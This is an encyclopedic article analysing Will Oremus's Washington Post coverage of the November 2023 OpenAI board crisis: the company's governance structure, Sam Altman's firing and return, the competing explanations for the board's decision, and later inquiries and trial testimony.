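# Will Oremus's coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

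## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the five days in November 2023

Will Oremus is a technology journalist who analysed the November 2023 leadership crisis at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for The Washington Post. He had covered technology since 2012, at Slate and then at OneZero, before the Post hired him in May 2021 for the new role of technology news analysis writer, according to the staff announcement in Roush's *Washington Post hires Oremus as tech news analysis reporter* (2021). The Atlantic hired him as a tech reporter in March 2026 (Roush, *The Atlantic hires Oremus to cover tech*, 2026).

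OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back five days later. On Monday 20 November, the Post published *The idea of OpenAI is dead* (2023), an analysis by Oremus, Julian Mark and Eli Tan that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted without a byline. The three reporters argued that the attempt to govern a leading AI company through a charity had failed, and that Microsoft stood to gain most from the failure.

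### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI, Inc. was formed in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit without shares or shareholders. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities gives its goal as advancing AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI later restated the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. From early on, its declared purpose also included AI safety, which is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control over them.

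In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much while still serving its mission (OpenAI, 2019). It therefore created a capped-profit subsidiary, whose investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed limit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Few start-up investments return a hundredfold, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI were extraordinarily successful.

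OpenAI's nonprofit board governed its for-profit subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the subsidiary's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

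When OpenAI announced all this, the subsidiary had around 100 employees and said it was "developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". By November 2023 it had about 770 employees, and ChatGPT had made it famous. Turning research models into products for sale had become a large part of its work, but the legal structure above it was still the one designed for a research laboratory.

Most of the money came from Microsoft, which by then had put in $13 billion, according to Fortune (2023). TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) explains that the nonprofit owned a management company, which controlled the for-profit side, and that Microsoft held a minority economic interest in the capped-profit subsidiary at the bottom of the chain, OpenAI Global, LLC. That interest gave Microsoft a claim on profits but no vote on who ran the business.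 BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out that an investor of this size would normally ask for a board seat and get one. OpenAI's board, however, had no obligation to offer one. The arrangement lasted, with changes, until a restructuring in October 2025.

Large technology companies that want to limit investors' influence usually give their founders more power. Meta and Google, for example, give their founders a special class of shares that lets them outvote everyone else, as an Associated Press report in Newsday (2023) explained. At OpenAI, by contrast, directors who owned nothing in the company could fire a founder.

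Microsoft had other kinds of leverage. It supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models and held an exclusive licence to much of the existing technology. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, whom Fortune quoted, said on 20 November, "The board has all the governance rights, and the investors have none". But the investors had the money, and Levine asked what the point of controlling OpenAI would be if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft.

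### Six directors and four votes

Many nonprofits have members outside the board who elect the directors and can remove them. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in California in 2017, the directors were the only members. They elected one another, and only they could remove a director, at any time and with or without cause. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the board as "answerable only to itself".

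The bylaws also allowed a majority to act without warning. A board meeting required notice to every director, at least 48 hours ahead by telephone or electronic message or four days ahead by first-class mail. But for decisions that belonged to the members, those with enough votes could act by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice to the others. Removing a director was one of these decisions, so a bare majority could remove colleagues from the board before they knew about it. The remaining directors would then make up the whole board and would not have to notify anyone else of a discussion about the chief executive.

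The 2017 bylaws set a maximum of seven directors, yet OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, which suggests that the directors had amended the bylaws in the meantime. Other provisions may also have changed by 2023. The events are at least consistent with the 2017 text. Fortune (2023) reported that Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, posted afterwards that he had not known in advance about the meeting to fire Altman.

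In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who was also the company's president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks from AI.

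The board had lost three members since the start of the year, and OpenAI had not filled their seats. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a director of Microsoft, left in March, saying he meant to invest in companies that might use OpenAI's software, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (2023). Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left to run for president. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's Neuralink, also left.

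These departures allowed four directors to remove Altman. A majority of the nine-member board was five, so the four would have needed Hoffman, Hurd or Zilis to join them. A majority of the remaining six was four. With Altman and Brockman on the other side, the removal required the votes of Sutskever and all three outsiders.

### From the firing to the return

The board seems to have voted to remove Altman on Thursday 16 November, a day before the public heard of it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives that date for the vote. The directors told Altman on a video call around midday on Friday 17 November, California time, and the announcement followed within the hour. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it no longer had confidence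 in his ability to lead, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, immediately became interim chief executive.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said Brockman would lose the chairmanship but remain an employee reporting to the new chief executive. That day he wrote to the staff, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers resigned too. OpenAI also said in the announcement that a majority of its directors were independent. This was true of the remaining board, where three of the four directors came from outside the company, but outsiders had made up only half of the six-member board before the vote.

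By Saturday evening newspapers were reporting that Altman was discussing a return. On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati, who had been interim chief executive for about two days. Shear, also an interim appointment, had publicly argued for slowing AI development, writing that if the current speed was 10, the aim should be 1 or 2. The technology blogger John Gruber (2023) singled out this remark when he heard of the appointment.

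Very late that night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Microsoft later offered jobs to all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees.

In an open letter on Monday 20 November, the staff told the board that its directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". According to the extracts in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the signatories complained that the board had never supplied written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests. They wanted all the directors to resign and Altman and Brockman to return, and warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. They also said the board had remarked that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

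The number of signatures rose through the day. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500, and Gruber reported about 700. Later accounts usually repeat the figure of 745 out of 770 employees from Axios' *OpenAI's drama has two likely endings. Microsoft will like either one* (2023), which gave both numbers as approximate. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) counted 747 signatures by the end of Monday. Both counts amount to about 97 per cent of the staff. It is harder to say how many would have left, because the letter did not commit anyone to resigning and the threat was never tested.

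The signatories included Murati, the first interim chief executive the board chose to replace Altman, and Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. On Monday Sutskever said publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. His reversal left three directors holding out, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. They still controlled the nonprofit and, through it, the company, but nearly the whole workforce now wanted them off the board.

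Oremus, Mark and Tan published their Post analysis when Shear was nominally in charge of OpenAI and Altman and Brockman had apparently gone to Microsoft. The letter and Sutskever's apology were already public. The analysis treated the move to Microsoft as the most likely outcome but noted suggestions that Altman "could make a triumphant return".

The move to Microsoft was not yet settled. On Tuesday 21 November Axios described it as Microsoft's "Plan A" and set out a Plan B, in which the board would resign and Altman would return to run an independent OpenAI. Nadella was willing to accept either, but he made clear in interviews on Monday that he would not accept the existing board and structure: "We definitely would want some governance changes. Surprises are bad". Meanwhile, rivals were trying to hire OpenAI's researchers. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered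 to match the pay of any who had resigned. The directors had not yet given way, although "intense discussions" to unify the company were under way, according to an internal memo.

Early on Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI posted that it had reached "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, as Fortune (2023) reported. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new three-member board with Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. The deal was to some extent a compromise, since D'Angelo, one of the four who had dismissed Altman, stayed on, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat.

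The formal handover came a week later, when Altman and Taylor wrote to the staff. Murati went back to being chief technology officer, and Brockman returned to help run the company. Altman told employees that OpenAI had not lost any of them. He also thanked Nadella and other Microsoft executives, who he said "were ready to welcome all of us if we couldn't achieve our primary goal", which implies that he had regarded the job at Microsoft as a fallback. Microsoft, which had learned of the firing only about a minute before the public did, would now have an observer on OpenAI's board who could attend meetings but not vote.

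## The Washington Post analysis of 20 November 2023

Oremus wrote the analysis with Mark and Tan, so the argument belongs to all three. Two days later, the Post published *Altman's polarizing past hints at OpenAI board's reason for firing him*, in which two other reporters, Dwoskin and Tiku (2023), tried to explain the firing through Altman's earlier career.

### The argument

Oremus, Mark and Tan began by explaining that OpenAI's founders made it a charity because they believed AI could threaten human existence and expected a nonprofit to put safety ahead of any race to develop and sell it. Even after OpenAI added its for-profit subsidiary, Altman "leaned on" the nonprofit's status, which helped him persuade regulators around the world that he was a responsible steward of AI and an ally in regulating it. The board's strength therefore mattered outside the company too. If the directors could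 not really remove Altman, regulators had been reassured by a safeguard that did not work.

According to the reporters, the directors thought they controlled an "emergency brake" on the development of AI, which they could pull if they sensed that commercialization was moving faster than society could adapt. The reporters wrote that when the board pulled it for the first time, on 17 November, "the lever broke off in its hand".

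The reporters asked Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, what went wrong at OpenAI. Kreps said the company had wanted to develop AI both fast and safely, which "worked fine for a while". Then ChatGPT started an industry-wide race to sell large language models, the type of AI system behind it, and OpenAI became "a victim of their own success". It needed revenue and investment to stay in the lead and relied on Altman to bring them in. Kreps believed the directors had hoped to rein things in by firing him but had underestimated his popularity. The result was a "principled ethos of safety, but no one left to implement it".

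The reporters thought Microsoft had gained from the crisis, because it could now employ Altman, and potentially many of his colleagues, without a nonprofit board above them. Most start-ups could not afford the computing power needed to compete with the largest technology companies, but OpenAI had been able to use Microsoft's money and machines. Microsoft, in turn, had used OpenAI's models in products including its Bing chatbot. Adam Struck, a venture capitalist, told the Post that Microsoft had "essentially acquired all of OpenAI's value for essentially zero", although Microsoft had already committed billions of dollars to OpenAI. Struck was also uneasy, because Altman "was obviously removed for a reason" and would have "no limitations at Microsoft".

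### Hedges and sources

The article is more tentative than its headline, which uses Struck's phrase "in the driver's seat" for Microsoft without attributing it to him. The reporters called Altman's move an "apparent leap" and wrote that OpenAI's future was not clear. They described the board's motives as "murky", adding only that worry about rapid commercialization had "reportedly" played some part. They also used "likely" in their closing judgment that the board could no longer hope to both lead the AI revolution and control it.

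Other writers were just as unsure about where Altman would end up. After Nadella's announcement, the newsletter Big Technology published *Sam Altman To Microsoft*, a list of implications that treated the move as agreed and then asked, "will he actually go?"

However, the reporters did not hedge about the emergency brake, and stated as fact, without a source, what the directors had thought. The image also fits poorly with their admission that the motives were murky, because it implies that the board fired Altman to slow AI down. If the directors fired him because they could not believe what he told them, they did what boards of all kinds do. There was already some evidence for this. In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written the day the article appeared, the technology journalist Casey Newton quoted a post by Shear, the new interim chief executive, who denied that the board had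 removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". The rest of the argument does not depend on the motive, though, because the directors were struggling to make their decision last whatever their reasons for it.

Of the six outside commentators in the article, four came from finance or business. Fred Havemeyer of Macquarie and Dan Ives of Wedbush were analysts who wrote notes for investors. Struck ran a venture capital firm, and Matt Calkins was chief executive of the software company Appian. The other two were Kreps and Deb Raji, an AI researcher and fellow at Mozilla, whose comments came from Twitter. The article has no interview with an OpenAI director, so the case for the board is missing. Sutskever appears only through his public apology, and the remaining directors appear mainly through their announcement and the staff's letter about them.

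This mix of sources suits the question of who had gained. Havemeyer wrote that Nadella "just pulled off a coup of his own", and Ives compared the hiring to a "World Series of Poker move for the ages". Such remarks are good evidence of how investors saw the news but much weaker evidence on whether a charity can govern an AI company. Yet the reporters cited "analysts" for the view that OpenAI's governance experiment had clearly backfired. Only Kreps discussed the experiment at any length. Calkins asked, "Are these the people keeping us safe from AI?" and answered that nobody in the market was infallible, a doubt that would apply to Microsoft's managers as well.

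Struck was confident that there would "never" be an antitrust issue, "because Sam was literally fired by the board". The firing explains why Altman was free to take another job, but the board had not fired any of the hundreds of other employees who might follow him, and their arrival would have made the hiring resemble a takeover.

Two of the commentators described outcomes that do not quite fit the headline. Havemeyer thought OpenAI might re-emerge as a much smaller research organization, closer to its founding mission. A "skeleton crew" might keep ChatGPT running for its more than 100 million weekly users, who would probably leave if the service got worse. OpenAI's original idea would then have outlived its business. Raji expected Altman's team to need at least six months to get started at Microsoft, and OpenAI to need at least as long to rehire and recover. The upheaval could therefore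 act as an accidental brake, amounting to the six-month pause in AI development that some leaders in the field had called for that spring.

### The power to dismiss and the power to make it hold

Oremus, Mark and Tan inferred from the board's defeat that its control had been an illusion. But the directors did have the legal power to dismiss Altman, and he was still out of office when the article appeared. Neither Microsoft nor the staff could vote to reinstate him. The board lacked the practical power to make the dismissal last, which required employees who would work under someone else, money to keep the company going, a successor, and an explanation that other people would accept.

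The board lost the employees' support almost at once. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, attributes the reversal of Altman's firing to the board's failure to persuade executives and staff that he should go. Newton thought the success of ChatGPT had made the nonprofit "an afterthought" to OpenAI's employees. They also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. They had all agreed to put the mission first, but that agreement could not make them stay.

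ChatGPT was not close to making a profit, and a former employee described OpenAI to Platformer as "a money incinerator". In Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, the technology business writer Ben Thompson pointed out that Microsoft had not yet paid out much of its promised investment, some of which was to be cloud computing credit. OpenAI had traded access to its technology for computing power, and Thompson concluded that the directors "ultimately had no leverage".

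The board's search for a successor also went badly. Murati, its first choice, was soon trying to bring Altman back. Nat Friedman, former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang, head of Scale AI, reportedly turned the directors down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival Anthropic, reportedly did the same when they raised a possible merger. Shear took the job but, unlike Altman, had no following among the staff.

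During the crisis, the directors also gave the public no specific example of Altman's alleged lack of candour. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees on the Saturday that the firing was due to a "breakdown in communication", not malfeasance. Newton argued that statements like this all but exonerated Altman, and that the board's silence had made him the hero of the story.

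The directors could have lined up a successor who wanted the job and put their evidence in writing before they acted. Newton doubted that this would have saved them. He thought the board "was never going to win a fight with" Altman, however well it explained itself. The shortage of money and the loyalty of the staff support that view, since both grew out of OpenAI's commercial success, as Kreps had argued. The more valuable the company became, the more its employees and investors stood to lose from any decision that put the mission first. Still, one badly prepared dismissal cannot show that a well-prepared one would have failed too. It supports a narrower conclusion than the headline, which is that a nonprofit board will struggle to overrule a popular chief executive when it depends on other people's money.

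The directors' legal power also mattered more than the image of a broken lever suggests. Altman could go to Microsoft without their permission, but he needed it to return to OpenAI. This gave the remaining directors bargaining power, and he came back without a board seat and with an agreement that his conduct would be investigated.

The brake that the Post reporters described had a further limit, which no amount of preparation could have removed. It applied only to OpenAI, not to the development of AI in general, as they had written. Less than two months before the crisis, Newton had asked Toner on stage at a technology conference whether she would really use the board's power to halt OpenAI's work on AGI, and she did not answer directly. The directors could have halted that work, or let the company collapse, but they had no authority over anyone who left. If most of the staff had moved to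 Microsoft, the research would have continued there, under a board with ordinary duties to shareholders.

### Other readings of the same events

Thompson published his article within hours of Nadella's announcement. He agreed that Microsoft had won and explained the gain more fully than the Post did. Microsoft had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology, short of AGI, including the source code and the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The licence would have let Altman's team build on OpenAI's existing models instead of starting again.

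Thompson, though, saw the "coup" that Havemeyer admired as partly Microsoft's way of rescuing itself. Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into products from Windows to Office, and had just released a chip tuned to run OpenAI's models. Thompson admitted that he had misjudged the partnership, since Microsoft had staked so much on an organization with no duty to make money for it.

Although Thompson wanted OpenAI's structure gone, he wrote that the directors' job was not to make money and that, if they believed Altman was failing the mission, they were "empowered to fire him". He also allowed that they might have had good cause. But he drew a very broad lesson from their defeat, arguing that it had disposed of the "myth" that a company could sensibly take any form other than a for-profit corporation.

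His evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. He blamed the board's weakness on its lack of capital, but a for-profit start-up can lack capital too. In the same article he called Anthropic's independence "increasingly tenuous", although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. If Anthropic also needed a giant partner to survive, the price of computing power was at least as much to blame as the nonprofit form. Thompson openly opposed both AI regulation and the people he called "AI doomers", and wrote in Stratechery that he was wary of a story that confirmed what he already believed.

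Newton began with the reasons for OpenAI's structure. Its founders had considered a government project but saw no feasible way to start one. They had also considered a company backed by venture capital but rejected it because they did not want a single business to control superintelligence. Newton also noted that nonprofits own the companies behind the Firefox browser and the Signal messaging app. Both are counterexamples to Thompson's rule, though neither product needs billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

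Newton thought the directors had "got almost everything wrong" but were right to worry about the terms on which companies were building AI. He also held Altman partly responsible, who was reportedly seeking billions of dollars for a separate company to make AI chips. Such a company might speed up AI development, while OpenAI's charity existed to promote caution. Newton thought that if Altman had concentrated on one job, he might have managed the board's concerns and still built a hugely successful business. The Post analysis leaves little room for that possibility, because it explains how commercial success led to dependence on Altman but leaves out how he behaved towards the board.

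A week later, with Altman back in charge, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) used the board's defeat to argue for "top-down government regulation" in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*. Thompson had watched the same collapse but opposed that remedy. The board's failure shows that one form of private restraint was weak, but not whether companies should face stronger restraint from outside or none.

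Altman never took the job at Microsoft, but the Post reporters' larger conclusion did not depend on it. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who hosts a podcast with Newton, took a similar view after Altman's return. In his column, reprinted by Portside as *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, he described a fight between people who saw AI as a profitable new tool and people who saw it as something like an alien life form that should be restrained. "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost," he wrote. He thought this was perhaps inevitable given the money involved, and good news for Microsoft and the thousands of other businesses that relied on OpenAI, since they faced less risk of another sudden upheaval.

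Roose thought the change was in who sat on the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had gone, and the new directors were the kind of business leaders one would expect to oversee a large technology company. Any advocates of caution who joined later would have to share power with people who cared more about executives and investors. This differs from the claim in the Post's headline. The nonprofit still controlled OpenAI after Altman's return, and its directors could still fire him, but Roose expected the new ones to be much less willing to try.

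## Why the board acted: safety, commerce and trust

Oremus, Mark and Tan wrote that worry about rapid commercialization had "reportedly" played some part in Altman's firing, repeating an explanation that several news organizations had given over the weekend. Most of the later evidence supports a different explanation, that the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. But the two explanations overlap, because the directors thought he had misled them about safety, among other things.

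### The first reports

Three of their colleagues at the Post had given the commercial explanation the day after the firing. In *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) described a struggle between Altman, who was pushing to commercialize OpenAI's technology, and Sutskever, who doubted the company's commitment to safety. The reporters relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter" and cautioned that it was still unclear what had prompted the board to act.

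In the year before the firing, some employees had complained that Altman's focus on consumer products and revenue conflicted with OpenAI's mission. Shortly before he was fired, Altman announced an app store for chatbots and a plan to share revenue with the people who built them. De Vynck and colleagues cited a January 2023 Forbes interview in which D'Angelo ruled out OpenAI ever joining the five largest technology firms. He evidently wanted some limit on OpenAI's commercial growth, but the remark came ten months before the vote and does not explain it.

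Other outlets told much the same story, but not all of them had separate evidence for it. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) traced the conflict to Altman's rush to popularize and commercialize AI, and took its account of the board's split from Bloomberg. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* also relied on Bloomberg, which had cited one unnamed source. It also cited a report from The Information that Sutskever had told staff Altman's behaviour undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development, a complaint a director could make without wanting development to slow down.

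### Effective altruism and the directors

The Post analysis of 20 November does not mention effective altruism. De Vynck and colleagues had alluded to it two days earlier as "a philanthropic movement closely tied to AI safety", and reported that Toner and McCauley worked for think tanks that received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's chief executive, had once held Toner's seat. According to De Vynck and colleagues, Open Philanthropy had put $30 million into OpenAI to gain that seat and steer the company towards AI safety.

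Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* made a fuller case that effective altruism had shaped the decision. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and her centre at Georgetown had started with a $55 million grant from it. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that supports effective altruist projects and received more than $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The article found nothing improper in these ties but assumed that all four directors "believed they were protecting humanity from future attacks by superhuman AI". Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, was harsher and blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", as quoted in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam* (Robison, 2023).

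However, the grants show only who funded the institutions where Toner and McCauley worked, and do not explain their votes. The two women had only two of the four votes they needed, and neither article gives Sutskever or D'Angelo a comparable tie to the movement. Click2Houston (2026) reported that Toner later testified that one starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to her with his own concerns. If so, the idea did not begin with the directors who had links to effective altruism.

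Effective altruism's influence is easier to see in the board's membership, since Open Philanthropy had wanted a seat there to promote safety. It may also have affected how long the directors held out. During the crisis, an OpenAI lawyer told Toner that the company might collapse and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once. She still said that even destroying OpenAI might "align with the mission". An effective altruist might easily accept that, but so might anyone who took OpenAI's charter literally.

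### Denials and staff complaints

OpenAI's own executives soon denied that safety was the cause. Lightcap wrote in his Saturday memo to staff that the decision was not a response to "anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". But he was relaying the board's reasons secondhand, and he told staff that senior executives had been "completely surprised" and were still talking to the board to understand its decision.

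Shear's denial carries more weight because he had asked the directors about their reasons before he took the job. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) printed his full post, in which he added that their reasoning was "completely different" from a specific disagreement on safety. He wrote that he would not have accepted the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". Shear had publicly favoured slowing AI development, so he had no obvious reason to hide a similar motive in the directors, although he did have customers and employees to reassure. He denied only a "specific" disagreement, so the directors may still have had a more general worry about safety.

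The denials continued after Altman's return. A senior employee told Semafor that staff had repeatedly heard that AI safety was not the heart of the dispute, but had not heard what was. Another source said the firing was not about the risks of OpenAI's technology or the pace of its progress. The source also said the directors had never received a letter from researchers about a supposed breakthrough called Q*, which some outlets had linked to the firing. When Toner (2023) resigned at the end of November, she wrote that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

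Toner's explanation matches the board's first announcement, which accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of moving too fast. By the time she gave that explanation, she had good reason to reject the image of a zealot trying to stop AI, but the directors issued the announcement before the backlash began.

On 8 December the Post reported that a small number of senior leaders had gone to the board that autumn and accused Altman of psychological abuse and of setting employees against one another. It cited two people familiar with the directors' thinking. Several employees said they feared retaliation. The directors did not call the behaviour abuse, but the complaints resembled some of their own dealings with Altman, and they were already debating whether they could hold him to account. The Post described the complaints as a major factor in the firing, which it said had "initially" appeared to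 be a clash over safe AI development, the explanation it had given in its own report of 18 November. Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* reproduces long extracts from the December article.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), published the same day, described the dispute that most damaged trust. Toner had co-written a research paper with some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Altman objected that it would look bad while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and in October he tried to have her removed from the board. Several people told Bloomberg that while doing so he misrepresented directors' views to one another. He reportedly told some of them that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go", which McCauley disputed.

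An OpenAI spokesperson replied that this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". But Bloomberg's sources said that during negotiations over his return, Altman had offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The directors had worried that an apology for one incident would make that incident look like the only reason for the firing. OpenAI also pointed out that its senior leadership had unanimously asked for Altman back, which it took as evidence that he was an effective chief executive who was open to other views.

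Bloomberg also reported a possible personal motive. OpenAI had reduced Sutskever's responsibilities in October, amid friction between him and both Altman and Brockman, and he later took his concerns to the board.

### The inquiry and Toner's reply

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the firing. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. It found that the firing followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It also concluded that the board's 17 November announcement accurately stated the directors' reasons.

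WilmerHale criticized the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. The firm found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding does not mean the removal was wrong, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal.

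Outsiders could not check the reasoning because OpenAI released only the summary, as Axios' *AI's destiny* noted. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the lack of disclosure had shocked many current and former employees, according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman told the reporters he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the inquiry. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors thought the doubts about the inquiry might make another one necessary.

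Toner gave her first long account on a podcast in May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quoted her accusation that Altman had spent years withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to Toner, Altman could always give an innocent explanation for any one incident, but all four directors eventually "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

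Toner's best-known example, that Altman didn't tell the board about the launch of ChatGPT, is one of her weaker ones. ChatGPT was a version of a model that OpenAI had released earlier in 2022, and its success surprised the company's leaders, according to Understanding AI. Altman may not have thought the launch important enough to mention. Toner also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", which would be much harder to excuse. OpenAI disputed her account and pointed to the later review, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*.

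Taylor and Summers, the new directors, answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes them as writing that WilmerHale had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman. But Toner had argued that the directors could not supervise safety if they could not trust what the chief executive told them about it, not that a dangerous product forced them to act. OpenAI's summary does not rule this out, because it clears the company's statements to investors, customers and business partners but not Altman's statements to the board.

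### Sutskever's memos and the trial

Farrow and Marantz also described the evidence that Sutskever had collected for the board. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, he compiled about 70 pages of memos on Altman and Brockman in autumn 2023, using Slack messages and personnel documents. Republic World, citing Sutskever's deposition, gives 52 pages, which may be the length of only one of the documents. According to thezvi, Sutskever was so wary of Altman that he sent the material to other directors as disappearing messages.

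Farrow and Marantz found many smaller allegations in the memos but no "smoking gun". Altman had allegedly offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who should appear in a live stream, and misled colleagues about safety requirements. Sutskever concluded that such behaviour did not create an environment "conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". On a call after the firing, the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. According to people on the call, he replied, "I can't change my personality". Altman told the magazine that he did not recall the exchange.

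The same investigation supports the view that products were crowding out safety work. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to research how to control highly capable AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1 and 2 per cent, and researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this. Sutskever therefore had a direct stake in the conflict between safety and commerce, although the charges in his memos mostly concern how Altman treated people.

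Several of those involved repeated their accounts under oath in spring 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict does not settle whether the charges against Altman were true. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman and had considered acting against him for at least that long. If that is right, his doubts began well before OpenAI reduced his role. He said he later signed the letter for Altman's reinstatement to try to save the company from destruction, so signing it did not retract his charges.

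Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). In her video deposition, McCauley listed similar concerns and added that other people at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She doubted that the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In 2024 she accused the old board of trying to make her a scapegoat and said she had given Altman her criticisms directly before directors asked about them.

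On the stand, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and attributed the conflict partly to "misunderstandings". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." The directors' broader complaint was that they could not supervise OpenAI with inaccurate information, whether or not Altman meant to mislead them.

### When dishonesty is a safety matter

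Some of the charges have little to do with safety. For example, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He replied that he did not benefit from it, and The Mendocino Voice reported his more general testimony that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest. Any company's board might object to a chief executive who did not disclose that he owned such a fund, or who offered two people the same job.

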